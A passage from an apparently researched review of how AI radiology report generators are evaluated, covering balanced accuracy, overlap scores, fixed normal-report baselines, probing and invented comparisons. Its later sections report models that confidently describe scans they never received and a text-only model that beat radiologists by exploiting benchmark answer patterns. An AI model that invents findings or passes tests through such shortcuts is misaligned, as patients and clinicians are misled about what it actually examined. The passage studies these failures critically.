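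Normal findings also come in stock phrases that cover several conditions at once. *RadJEPA* (2026), which describes an image encoder for chest X-rays, points out that some of its generated reports deny both pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) although the radiologist had reported an effusion.

The problem is probably worse for CT, which produces a three-dimensional image with millions of points. There are fewer CT reports to train on, and any one scan lacks most of the findings a model has to learn. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four CT models and found that they kept producing a few generic reports. The models reported 19 to 30% of the cases for the most common quarter of findings and 0 to 9% for the rarest quarter.

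### A high accuracy that finds no disease

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scans are abnormal and a program writes "normal" for all of them. It is right 950 times, so its accuracy is 95%, although it finds no disease. Balanced accuracy exposes this by giving the sick and the healthy equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of abnormal scans called abnormal + share of normal scans called normal) / 2

The first share is called sensitivity and the second specificity. For this program they are 0% and 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A program that caught 40 of the 50 abnormal scans and wrongly flagged 190 of the 950 normal ones would be far more useful. Its accuracy would be only 80%, but its balanced accuracy would also be 80%.

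*TransXplainRRG* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model that a radiologist assessed on 100 cases. The model identified all five normal cases, which the paper presents as evidence that the model avoids false negatives. But a program that always wrote "normal" would also have identified all five, so only the other 95 cases can show whether the model misses disease.

### How word overlap can favour the wrong report

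Developers have often scored generated reports by the words they share with the radiologist's report. A simple version of such a score is

overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in generated report + words in radiologist's report).

Here is an invented example:

- Radiologist: "Heart size is normal. No pleural effusion. Large right pneumothorax."
- First generated report: "Heart size is normal. No pleural effusion. No right pneumothorax."
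- Second generated report: "Big pneumothorax on the right. Normal heart. No effusion."

The first report shares nine words with the radiologist's and scores 18/20 = 0.90, although it lists the only finding that needs treatment as absent. The second shares six words and scores 12/19 = 0.63, although it is correct. The two reports would score 0.90 and 0.32 on ROUGE-L, a widely used measure that also requires the shared words to be in the same order.

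Newer scores compare words by meaning, but this doesn't solve the problem. In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) altered correct reports on spine scans and measured how far BERTScore, one such score, fell. Reversing the diagnosis by adding or removing a "no" lowered the score by 6.6%, exactly as much as a harmless paraphrase did. Superficial changes to the structure, such as adding a standard header, lowered it by 11.5%.

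Real models can also score well on wording and poorly on diagnosis. Of the five systems that Maye-Lasserre and colleagues compared, SAMF had the highest ROUGE-L score (0.388) and the lowest F1 for detecting abnormalities (0.097).

### Counting findings instead of words

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for comparing the medical content of two reports. The method uses a language model (Google's Gemma 4 31B in the main experiments) and has three stages.

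The first stage splits each report into findings, such as "small left pleural effusion" or "no pneumothorax", and labels each one critical, urgent, notable or routine. The label depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. For example, "no pulmonary embolism" is critical if the scan was ordered to look for a blood clot in the lungs. The second stage pairs findings about the same thing, even if they disagree, so "moderate pulmonary oedema" (fluid in the lungs) is paired with "no pulmonary oedema". In the third stage, fixed rules and the language model grade the differences within each pair, such as left instead of right or a wrong size.

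The main result is a count:

significant errors = significant findings missed or contradicted + unsupported significant claims

All findings except routine ones are significant. In the worked example, the patient had a scan to rule out an embolism. The generated report makes three significant errors. It doesn't mention that there is no embolism, denies an oedema that the radiologist described, and adds a pneumonia that the radiologist didn't mention. A disagreement about wear in the spine doesn't count because that finding is routine. Extra normal statements that the radiologist's report doesn't contradict aren't penalised.

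RadMatch's error counts agree fairly well with radiologists' own. On one set of chest X-ray reports, the rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 means that both put the reports in the same order. Between pairs of radiologists, it was 0.81. RadMatch is less reliable at separating significant errors from insignificant ones. When radiologists reviewed its decisions on 60 scans, they agreed that 93.6% of the errors were real, but that only 75 of the 100 it had labelled significant were significant.

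### Most CT models do worse than a fixed report

Corbière and colleagues used this count to compare report generators with a fixed normal report. For each dataset, they took the report's text from normal reports in the training set and used it for every patient, whatever the scan showed. For MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of hospital chest X-rays, they started from the most common normal findings text, which appeared word for word in 1,136 of the 62,101 normal training reports.

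The table gives the results for 10 chest X-ray models on three datasets and 13 CT models on four datasets, though not every CT model was run on every dataset. Recall is the share of the radiologist's significant findings that a report conveys without a major error. The model with the best recall often does not have the fewest errors.

| Dataset | Errors per report, fixed text | Errors per report, best model | Recall, fixed text | Recall, best model | Models that beat the fixed text |
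|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (X-ray) | 2.53 | 2.08 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 3 of 10 |
| IU-Xray (X-ray) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0 of 10 |
| CheXpert Plus (X-ray) | 2.98 | 2.19 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3 of 10 |
| CT-RATE (chest CT) | 2.11 | 1.67 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 2 of 11 |
| CTRG-Chest (chest CT) | 2.39 | 2.63 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0 of 10 |
| Merlin-CT (abdominal CT) | 5.34 | 5.38 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 of 10 |
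| AMOS-MM (abdominal CT) | 2.41 | 2.79 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0 of 10 |

A model beats the fixed text only if it avoids more misses than it adds unsupported claims. CheXagent-2 3B, the best model on MIMIC-CXR, had 1.03 fewer misses per report than the fixed text and 0.58 more unsupported claims, so it beat the fixed text. On Merlin-CT, the best model had 1.27 fewer misses and 1.31 more unsupported claims, so it gained nothing. Of the 41 CT results, 38 were significantly worse than the fixed text. In 27 of the 41, the model had not trained on that dataset, which makes the task harder, but only two of the other 14 beat the fixed text.

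The recall of 0.60 on IU-Xray is less impressive than it seems, because a text written without the image reached 0.43. That text scores well because most of these X-rays are normal and about half of the significant findings are statements that some condition is absent. On MIMIC-CXR the gap is much wider, 0.49 compared with 0.13, so the best models there clearly use the image.

Comparing total errors treats a missed finding and an unsupported one as equally bad, which they may not be. When Corbière and colleagues had radiologists assess CT reports with planted errors, the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings they logged to be insignificant. If an unsupported finding counts half as much as a missed one, 7 of the 41 CT results beat the fixed text instead of 2. If it counts a quarter as much, 13 do. The best model's tie with the fixed text on Merlin-CT could therefore easily become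 a win, but most CT models would still lose.

The older scores would not have shown any of this. On CT-RATE, the fixed text had a ROUGE-L of 0.448, the highest of any report. NVIDIA's NV-Reason-CT, which made the fewest significant errors there, scored only 0.250. Five of the six text scores that Corbière and colleagues tried ranked the fixed text first on this dataset, while two scores that check for particular diseases ranked it last.

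### When the expected finding is an abnormality

The fixed text can only err by missing abnormalities, but models can also report common abnormalities that aren't there. On CT-RATE, a model called CT-CHAT reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 57% of the studies where the radiologist's report mentioned it and in 49% of those where it didn't. For emphysema, the figures were 65% and 58%. NV-Reason-CT reported atelectasis in 47% of the studies where the radiologist's report mentioned it and 11% of those where it didn't.

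A doctor would learn very little from CT-CHAT's mention of atelectasis. If a quarter of patients have the condition and the radiologist's report is treated as correct, a mention by CT-CHAT would raise the probability of atelectasis from 25% to only 28%, because CT-CHAT is hardly more likely to mention it when it is present than when it is absent (57/49 = 1.16). A mention by NV-Reason-CT would raise the probability to 59%.

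Merlin, an abdominal CT model, wrote that the patient had had a hysterectomy, the surgical removal of the uterus, in 84% of the studies in its own dataset, and in 86% of those where the radiologist had described a prostate. Most patients have not had this operation, so a preference for the most common case can't explain the error. Perhaps the model learned to write the phrase whenever it described the pelvis.

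*HalluCXR* (2026) found that the abnormalities models most often invented on chest X-rays were common ones, led by lung opacity, a hazy or white area on the film. The same models also missed rarer abnormalities, including 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraces.

The spine study shows that an expectation can depend on location. Palau and colleagues gave five families of models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.0 and Google's MedGemma, one MRI slice through the middle of the lower back. The reports from ChatGPT-5.0 and the largest MedGemma were fluent and got the best text scores. But when the researchers asked which of six discs had a given problem, balanced accuracy was 50 to 56%, close to guessing.

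The large MedGemma model almost never reported a problem in the upper discs. For the second-lowest disc, it reported a problem in 74% of the cases that had one and 66% of those that didn't. For the lowest disc, the rates were 84% and 71%. Disc problems are most common at these two levels, so the model was mostly reporting where they usually occur. It may also have missed some problems because a middle slice doesn't show the sides of the spine, where nerves can be trapped.

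MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model for chest X-rays, was given a spine scan and wrote that the lungs were "well expanded and clear". It then described severe degeneration of the spine. The model was not intended for spine scans, but its description of the lungs could hardly have come from the image.

Palau and colleagues gave the models a second picture in which another program had coloured suspicious discs. They report large gains in sensitivity, but this is partly because the models reported problems more often overall. At the disc between the third and fourth lumbar vertebrae, MedGemma's sensitivity rose from 1.5% to 87.5% while its specificity fell from 100% to 17.5%, so its balanced accuracy barely changed, from 50.8% to 52.5%. The largest gain in balanced accuracy was at the disc between the first and second lumbar vertebrae, from about 51% to 56%.

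### Five models and radiologists in an emergency department

All these comparisons assume that the radiologist's report is right. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a better reference for individual findings, the CT scans that 478 emergency patients in Seoul had on the same day as their chest X-rays. A CT scan shows many things that an X-ray can't, so the researchers could check both the models and the original radiologists against it.

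Three chest radiologists also rated all the reports without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the share of ratings in which they identified an unacceptable, clinically significant miss, the share in which they called the language clear, and the number of cases of two conditions that each source found.

| Source of report | Unacceptable, significant miss | Clear language | Pleural effusions found (of 202) | Pneumothoraces found (of 9) |
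|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3% | 82.9% | 138 | 7 |
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 78.1% | 87 | 7 |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 69.7% | 145 | 2 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 78.4% | 88 | 5 |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 88.4% | 97 | 4 |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 88.0% | 43 | 0 |

Alibaba's Lingshu wrote some of the clearest reports but had the most serious misses. A 26-year-old man with chest pain had a large pneumothorax on the right, which the other four models reported and Lingshu missed. It was clearly visible on the X-ray, so the limits of X-rays don't explain the miss. Lingshu also missed the other eight pneumothoraces. But it reported an enlarged heart in 155 of the 403 patients whose heart was of normal size on CT, so it was not simply writing normal reports.

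MedGemma found the most effusions, but it also reported effusions in 69 of the 276 patients who had none. Its median report was 275 words long, while the radiologists' median was 5. Listing more possible diseases means fewer are missed, but the reports take longer to read and lead to more false alarms.

AIRead did better than the radiologists on both ratings. It is a commercial product from the Korean company Soombit.ai, and the study's two senior authors work for the company and hold shares in it. A colleague without ties to the company controlled the data and did the analysis. The radiologists may have been at a disadvantage because a national doctors' strike increased their workload for part of the period. AIRead's result is promising, but another group should repeat the study elsewhere.

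### What a radiologist's silence means

Many of the numbers above depend on how the scorer treats a finding that the radiologist didn't mention. RadMatch treats it as absent, as does the label-extraction prompt in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), which instructs a language model to output 0 if a finding is absent or the report doesn't mention it.

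Lim and colleagues' data allow a rough check for individual diseases. In 384 patients, the radiologists either did not mention an effusion or said there was none, but CT showed one in 115 (30%). They did the same for pneumothorax in 470 patients, and CT showed one in only 2. A report that omitted or denied the finding was therefore good evidence against a pneumothorax but poor evidence against an effusion. Some of the effusions were probably too small to see on an X-ray, and these radiologists wrote unusually short reports, so the 30% may not apply elsewhere.

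Radiologists may also omit a visible finding if the patient's history makes it irrelevant, as *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) notes. A model that gets only the image cannot learn this rule, so it learns that such findings sometimes go unmentioned. In *TransXplainRRG*, the model described a pacemaker that was visible on the X-ray but missing from the radiologist's report. Scoring the model against that report would count the pacemaker as an invented finding.

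Reports that omit normal findings cause a different problem. *SemEnrich* (2026) describes a method that adds missing normal findings to training reports. The method inserted "normal heart size" into 22.0% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR. A model trained on the fuller reports may score lower on word overlap when the radiologist's report is brief, even if the model's report contains nothing false.

The style of the reference report can change which model ranks first. Jeong (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, rewrote radiologists' reports without changing their medical meaning and used the rewritten versions as references to compare nine models. Shortening the passages on normal findings moved one model from third place to first. RadMatch avoids much of this problem because it ignores routine normal statements that appear in only one of the two reports being compared.

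True abnormalities that the radiologist left out are still a problem for this comparison. Corbière and colleagues calculated how many there would have to be to change their results. For the most favourable model to tie with the fixed text, 43% of its unsupported claims on CTRG-Chest and 69% on AMOS-MM would have to stop counting as errors. About half as many would be enough if they were true findings, because the fixed text would then have missed them. Even that is a lot, but the effusion figures suggest that it may be possible for some kinds of finding.

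CT-CHAT asserted atelectasis in 49% of the patients whose reports don't mention it, and unmentioned cases are unlikely to fully explain this rate. Even if half of these patients had atelectasis, and CT-CHAT detected 57% of those cases, as it did when the radiologist mentioned it, it would still have asserted atelectasis in 41% of the patients who didn't have it.

### Systems that do better

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues built a system, CLarGen, that detects diseases before it writes anything. A classifier first estimates the probability of each of 18 findings. The system then retrieves past reports with similar findings, and a language model writes the new report from these and the list of findings. The classifier learns with the loss

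loss = −weight × (1 − p)² × log(p),

where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The weight is larger for rarer findings. If the classifier is already 90% sure of the right answer, the middle factor is 0.01, and if it gave the right answer only 10%, the factor is 0.81. Thousands of easy normal cases therefore no longer outweigh a few missed diseases.

CLarGen reported 63% of the cases in the rarest quarter of findings, while the four older models reported at most 9%. Its F1 was 0.486, and theirs was at most 0.194. Its ROUGE-L was lower than that of three of them. Its average precision was only 0.405, so it probably still makes many false claims. Corbière and colleagues didn't include CLarGen in their comparison, where it might not have beaten a fixed text either. It also uses a different image encoder from the older models, so we can't tell from its success whether they failed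 to detect the diseases or detected them but left them out of the report.

Harrison.ai, an Australian company, uses a similar idea in its training data. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes adding extra examples of rare diseases so that the model would not favour common ones. In the company's own tests, the model was the only system evaluated that met the passing standard in a simulated British radiology exam. It also reads mammograms and X-rays of bones and the abdomen, but no authority has cleared it for clinical use.

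Mall and colleagues cite two outside evaluations of the earlier version, Harrison.Rad 1. In a study with radiologists from three hospital groups, 5.7% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports contained invented information, compared with 10.8% for Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 and 19.3% for MAIRA-2. In the other, run by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, evaluators found its reports clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports.

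## Abnormalities lost, and comparisons invented, when the report is written

Most CT models make more significant errors than a fixed text describing a normal scan, but counting errors doesn't show whether a model missed an abnormality or detected it and left it out of the report. To find out which, Liang, Yang and colleagues (*SelfCue*, 2026) measured how well they could identify 18 abnormalities in chest CT scans at successive stages of a report generator, from the image encoder to the finished text.

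### Looking for abnormalities in the model's internal numbers

They did this by probing, the method used in the studies described earlier to recover depth from models' hidden states. Here the probe is a small classifier trained to predict from the network's internal numbers whether a scan shows, for example, a pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart).

The probe here was CheapCT, introduced in *When Do Cheap Probes Predict Expensive Training?* (Liang, Xu et al., 2026). It learns how much weight to give each image token, taking its position into account, and combines the tokens into one prediction per abnormality. CheapCT could recover where organs lie, but probes that ignored position couldn't do so from the same tokens, so a poor probe score doesn't prove that the information is absent.

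Liang and colleagues scored every stage by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen scan with the abnormality gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Averaged over the 18 abnormalities, the AUROC was 0.848 for the tokens entering the language model. It stayed between 0.839 and 0.848 at every layer they probed, then fell to 0.739 in the written report. The drop was similar with another image encoder (0.100) and with a larger language model (0.112). They conclude that the information is still present at the end of the network and is lost only when the model turns its hidden states into words.

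### A written report would score lower anyway

Part of this drop would occur even without a failure. As in the earlier example, a model that puts the chance of a pneumothorax at 34% will probably still report that there is none, just as it will for a second patient at 1%. The probe ranks the first patient above the second, but the two reports are the same on this point.

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves that the usual AUROC of a yes-or-no answer is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is the balanced accuracy from the previous section. This can be much lower than the AUROC of the score behind the answer. If the probe's scores for scans with and without an abnormality form two bell curves of equal width, turning each score into yes or no with a cut-off lowers an AUROC of 0.848 to 0.77 at best, and that fall would be three quarters of the measured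 drop.

The comparison in *SelfCue* is slightly less lopsided. Liang and colleagues used RadBERT, a language model for radiology text, to estimate the probability of each abnormality from the report, so a hedged sentence can get an intermediate score. But RadBERT can't recover a difference between two patients whose reports have the same wording.

Muschelli suggests that it may be fairer to apply a cut-off to the continuous score and compare sensitivity and specificity. *SelfCue* contains most of the figures for this. With a cut-off of 0.75, the probe listed an average of 2.54 abnormalities per scan, while the original generator's reports mentioned 2.37. The probe's list included 49% of the abnormalities that were present, and the reports included 34%. Of the abnormalities the probe listed, 57% were present, compared with 51% of those in the reports. These figures imply balanced accuracies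 of roughly 0.71 and 0.63, so the gap remains but shrinks from 0.11 to about 0.08.

### Did the generator know what it left out?

A probe can score well even if the generator doesn't use the information the probe detects. To test whether the generator uses it, an experimenter would have to change the information and check whether the report changes, much as Zhang and colleagues blocked routes through a robot's network. Liang and colleagues did not do this with the hidden states. They cite Liu (2026), who could decode the relevant information from medical language models but could not correct the models' errors by shifting the hidden states in a fixed direction.

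The probe also read only the hidden states for the prompt, which the model computes before it writes anything. The loss could begin later but still inside the network, for instance in the states that produce the word "no" in "no pericardial effusion". The evidence therefore doesn't locate the loss as precisely as "when the hidden state becomes words".

There is some evidence that report generators use the information a probe can find. For the CheapCT paper, Liang and colleagues trained report generators on nine variants of image encoders, and the variants with better probe scores also led to reports with more accurate diagnoses (rank correlation 0.90). This shows that the information matters on average, but not that a generator had information about any particular abnormality it left out.

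Better reporting could fix only some of the omissions. The original generator reported about half of the abnormalities that were present and on the probe's list, and 15% of those that were present but not on the list. By a rough calculation from these averages, 36% of the abnormalities the generator omitted were on the list. The other 64% scored below the probe's cut-off, so catching them would require a better encoder, or a lower cut-off with more false alarms.

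Some of these abnormalities may not be visible in the scans. CT-RATE labels an abnormality as present if a radiologist reported it, and the radiologist may have known things that the scan doesn't show.

### Cueing the report with the probe's list

SelfCue, the method the paper is named after, adds the probe's list to the generator's prompt. The prompt might begin "Findings to report: Atelectasis, Consolidation" and then ask for the report. The original generator had never received such a list, so Liang and colleagues trained it further on a mix of prompts with no list, with the correct list, and with a list containing about as many errors as the probe makes.

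The model then scores each possible next word twice, with the list and without it. SelfCue combines the scores using the same formula as Ogunleye and colleagues' method for robot planners, but the scores without the list replace those from the distorted input. The formula favors words that the list makes more likely. The strength of the correction, α, is 1, or 0 if the list is empty. For one scan showing consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the original generator left the finding out of its report, and so did the retrained one, even with "consolidation" on its list. The word appeared in the report only when the formula was used.

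Running the model twice per word is slow, so Liang and colleagues used SelfCue as a teacher. It wrote a report for every training scan, and a student model learned to produce those reports from the scan alone, without a list. A probe does unrealistically well on scans it was trained on, so they divided the training scans into five parts and made the list for each part with a probe trained on the other four. The teacher's mistakes then fell mostly on scans that are hard to read. When they instead added random errors to the correct lists, the student could not predict the teacher's mistakes from the image and became too cautious, mentioning 1.53 abnormalities per scan instead of 2.25.

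| System | Present abnormalities reported | Reported abnormalities that were present | F1 | Reported if listed but absent | Reported if present but not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 34% | 51% | 0.395 | 39% | 15% |
| Retrained, with list | 37% | 59% | 0.430 | 61% | 4% |
| SelfCue (teacher) | 45% | 58% | 0.481 | 86% | 2% |
| Student | 43% | 58% | 0.462 | 58% | 11% |

The teacher found more abnormalities than the original generator, and a larger share of what it reported was right. But it repeated 86% of the probe's false alarms and rarely reported abnormalities the probe had missed. The student learned from the teacher's reports, yet it repeated fewer of the probe's false alarms and more often reported abnormalities the probe had missed.

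Liang and colleagues also had a language model compare whole reports with the radiologists'. It counted 1.47 false findings per report for the original generator, 1.19 for the teacher and 1.09 for the student. It also found that the student missed about as many findings as the original generator (3.47 and 3.45 per report), so the student's gains may be confined to the 18 abnormalities. But the language model's scoring may be too crude to settle this. When the teacher received the correct list instead of the probe's, its F1 rose to 0.869, but the language model's overall score stayed at 0.51.

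The improvement may be smaller than it appears in the table. When Liang and colleagues repeated the training three times, choosing the settings on separate patients, the original generator averaged 0.424 and the teacher 0.489. In the CheapCT paper, the same encoder and language model have an F1 of 0.49 without any cue. The two papers may use different cut-offs for RadBERT's probabilities. With the best cut-off for each abnormality, the original generator scores 0.482 and the teacher 0.542.

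The teacher's success is weak evidence that the generator had already detected what it left out. SelfCue worked about equally well when the probe read the image tokens before they reached the language model, so the list could just as well come from a separate classifier, as it does in CLarGen.

The student's results are stronger evidence because the student gets only the scan. In a test with an earlier set of teacher reports, a student trained from scratch reached an F1 of 0.474, almost the same as one that started from the retrained generator (0.483). Extra training therefore can't explain the gain. The same image tokens lead to better reports when the training reports are different, perhaps because the teacher mentions what is detectable more consistently than radiologists do.

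The gains were largest for the rarest abnormalities, where the bias towards describing the image as normal should be strongest. With the best cut-offs, the teacher's F1 was 0.105 higher than the original generator's for the six rarest abnormalities and 0.037 higher for the six most common.

### Comparisons with scans the model never received

Report generators also invent comparisons with earlier scans they were never given. Radiologists usually have a patient's earlier scans, so they write that an effusion is "unchanged" or that a collapsed lung is "new from prior exam". A model that trains on these reports with only the current image can learn how often radiologists make such comparisons but not when they are justified, so it makes them for any patient.

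In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) give examples from a small version of MedGemma that they trained in this way on chest X-rays. The model described an enlarged heart, a small effusion and an opaque area behind the heart as "unchanged" in one report, and an effusion as having decreased in size in another, though it had no earlier image in either case. An encoder that captured more detail would not prevent this, because the current X-ray doesn't show how large the effusion was before.

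To measure the error, Kang and colleagues trained a second version of the same model with clinical context: extra views of the chest, the reason for the scan, the imaging technique, and up to two earlier studies with their reports. They tested both versions without this context and counted the reports that contained at least one of 33 words or phrases, such as "unchanged", "worsened" and "compared to".

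For the findings section, the count fell from 611 of 2,668 reports (22.9%) to 285 (10.7%). For the impression, the short summary with the diagnosis, it fell from 1,734 of 3,955 (43.8%) to 1,021 (25.8%). Neither version had earlier scans during the test, so the difference comes from training. The second version was trained on examples with and without earlier studies, and could learn that comparisons belong mainly in reports on patients who have them. Its prompts also requested a comparison only when there was an earlier study to compare with.

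The exact percentages are uncertain. "Increased" can describe a dense area on a single image, and "comparison" would also match a statement that no earlier scan was available for comparison. Other phrases, such as "again seen", are not among the 33. Kang and colleagues counted both versions the same way, so the large reduction is probably real even if the percentages are off.

The count also covers patients who had earlier scans. Kang and colleagues withheld those scans from the models, so some of the comparisons may have been true by luck. The models still had no basis for them, and a doctor who read "unchanged" would wrongly assume that the model had compared the two images.

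### What clinical context adds when the model has it

Training with context and then withholding it made little difference to the diagnoses. On the main test set, the score for medical content (an F1 on a scale of 0 to 100) rose by 0.5 points for findings and fell by 1.1 for impressions. Supplying context only during use changed the scores by 0.3 points or less. With context in both training and use, the score rose from 40.2 to 43.4 for findings and from 52.7 to 57.1 for impressions.

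Earlier scans accounted for little of this improvement. Kang and colleagues added the kinds of context one after another, and the last step, which supplied the earlier scans and a note on what the radiologist had compared, raised the scores by 0.3 and 1.2 points. An earlier scan may help mainly by giving the model something real to compare. But Kang and colleagues counted invented comparisons only in tests without context, so it is unclear how often the model's comparisons are correct when it has the earlier scan.

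More context can also make a small model perform worse. When CheXagent-3B was given all the context, it often wrote only a word or two, such as "Pneumothorax", in place of the impression, and its score fell from 54.3 to 46.0.

Giving a model the reason for the scan is risky because it can suggest the answer. In one case from the dataset, the request was to check whether a large effusion on the right had gone after doctors drained it. The radiologist found a moderate effusion and a new pneumothorax. A model that relied on the request would have reported a large effusion and missed the pneumothorax. Pairing X-rays with deliberately wrong requests would show how often models make this mistake.

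For patients without earlier scans, flagging every "unchanged" in the report is a simpler safeguard than retraining. The software can check whether it supplied an earlier study, just as a program can reject a robot's plan that names an absent object. Based on Kang and colleagues' figures, it would still have to flag about a quarter of the impressions from the model trained with context.

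## Medical findings described when no scan was supplied

Some report generators compare a patient's scan with an earlier one they never received. General-purpose models sometimes receive no image at all and still describe a scan, when they should reply that there is no image. *MIRAGE*, the Stanford paper from March 2026 that gave this behaviour its name, tests it on medical and everyday questions. Since there is no image to misread, the description comes from the model's prior and the wording of the prompt.

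### Two hundred questions without images

The Stanford researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with ten questions in each of 20 categories. The categories range from chest X-rays and skin lesions to licence plates and paintings. The researchers sent each question as text, without an image and without any mention that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged the answers, and the researchers calculated

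mirage rate = 100% − share of answers that mention the missing image or express uncertainty.

The tests covered 2025 versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. Averaged over the categories, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a crowd and a large stroke in the left half of a brain, though it had received neither image.

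The measure can both overcount and undercount mirages. It might count an answer that only advises the user to see a doctor, because that answer mentions neither a missing image nor any doubt. It would not count an answer that invents a fracture and then expresses some doubt about it.

For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% when the researchers added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Developers often use such instructions in evaluations. The instruction implies that there is an image, so the higher rate partly measures how models respond to a misleading prompt. But an application could easily send the same instruction with every request, including those where the image got lost.

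### Why the invented findings lean towards disease

To find out what a model invents, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image: a skin mole, an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. Each prompt said that an image was attached, but none was. They repeated each request with 200 random seeds, which vary the words the software picks when several are probable. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases taken together were much more common. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

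Models that report normal findings by default have the opposite bias, which they learn from hospital reports that are mostly normal. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that images get into general training collections because they are noteworthy. If so, melanomas would make up a larger share of the mole photographs in those collections than of moles in real life. This explanation fits Gemini's diagnoses, but it is still a hypothesis.

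The wording of the request may matter as much. The researchers asked about "my" mole and wanted a "final diagnosis", which suggests that something is wrong. When they asked GPT-5 whether a missing chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, it wrote an entirely normal report. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced chest X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat and asked whether a particular finding was present. Whenever three of the models gave an answer, it was "no". So a model with no evidence may report a disease when asked for a diagnosis, but report none when asked a yes-or-no question. Nobody has yet asked the same model both kinds of question, which would show how much of the bias comes from the wording.

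### What the mirage score measures

The Stanford researchers also measured how well models do on image benchmarks without the images. They define

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

MicroVQA, for example, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them correctly (456) without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without the images, is therefore 43.8/61.5, or 71%. Across four models and six benchmarks, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

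The mirage score doesn't correct for guessing. MicroVQA's questions have up to five options. If all have five, correcting for the 20% that a random guesser would get right lowers GPT-5.1's score from 71% to 57%. The correction matters even more for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark from which the researchers used 430 yes-or-no questions. A model with 80% accuracy on these questions would have a mirage score of 63% even if it guessed at random when the images were missing.

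The researchers also conclude that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the improvement from adding them, which would put every mirage score above 50%. On MMMU-Pro, a set of four-option questions on academic subjects, GPT-5.1's score is 63%, but the correction for guessing lowers it to 45%. Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent with the claim even without a correction. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 MicroVQA questions correctly without images (32.1%) and 68.8% correctly with them, so the images added 36.7 points. The two sets of figures may come from different runs.

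Still, the models clearly do much better than chance without images. Ahmed and colleagues give a formal reason why training tolerates this. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible one that ignores it, and show that

extra loss from ignoring the image = average loss given the question − average loss given the question and image.

This difference is how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question about a disease is "no" 90% of the time, and the image always determines the answer. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. A model that ignores the image but has learned that 90% of the answers are "no" has a loss of 0.33, and one that reads the image perfectly has a loss of 0. A model can therefore make more than half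 of the possible improvement without using the image.

Ordinary training examples also come with the right image, so the loss never penalises a confident answer to a question whose image is missing.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. The Stanford researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model, which can't process images, on 100,000 of the public training questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, it scored higher than all the frontier models in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also explained its answers, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

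The model did well because the questions and their options give away many of the answers. It can't diagnose anyone from an X-ray. For example, if the question writers tended to describe the true finding in more detail than the false ones, a model could learn to pick the most detailed option, and 100,000 examples are enough to learn many weaker patterns too. The researchers think some of these patterns come from language models that helped write benchmark questions. The radiologists presumably hadn't practised on thousands of questions from the same source, so the comparison is a poor measure of their skill.

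The result is a strong reason to distrust scores on ReXVQA, but testing a model without visual input can't show how well other models use images. The AI critic Marcus draws a broader conclusion in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, where he treats the result as a sign that something is badly wrong with today's models. He adds that jobs requiring visual understanding, such as architect or film editor, probably won't be vulnerable until entirely new techniques appear.

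### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers often remove the image and ask a model to guess, to find questions that can be answered without it. The Stanford researchers tested this method with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. In one condition they only removed the image, and in the other they also told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess.

Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when the model was told to guess, even though it had the same information about the answer in both conditions. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. The researchers infer that a model answering as if it had an image draws on patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction to guess makes the model reason less carefully. The experiment used only one model and one wording, so it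 can't show which explanation is right. Either way, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess will miss some of the questions that models can answer without the image.

### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

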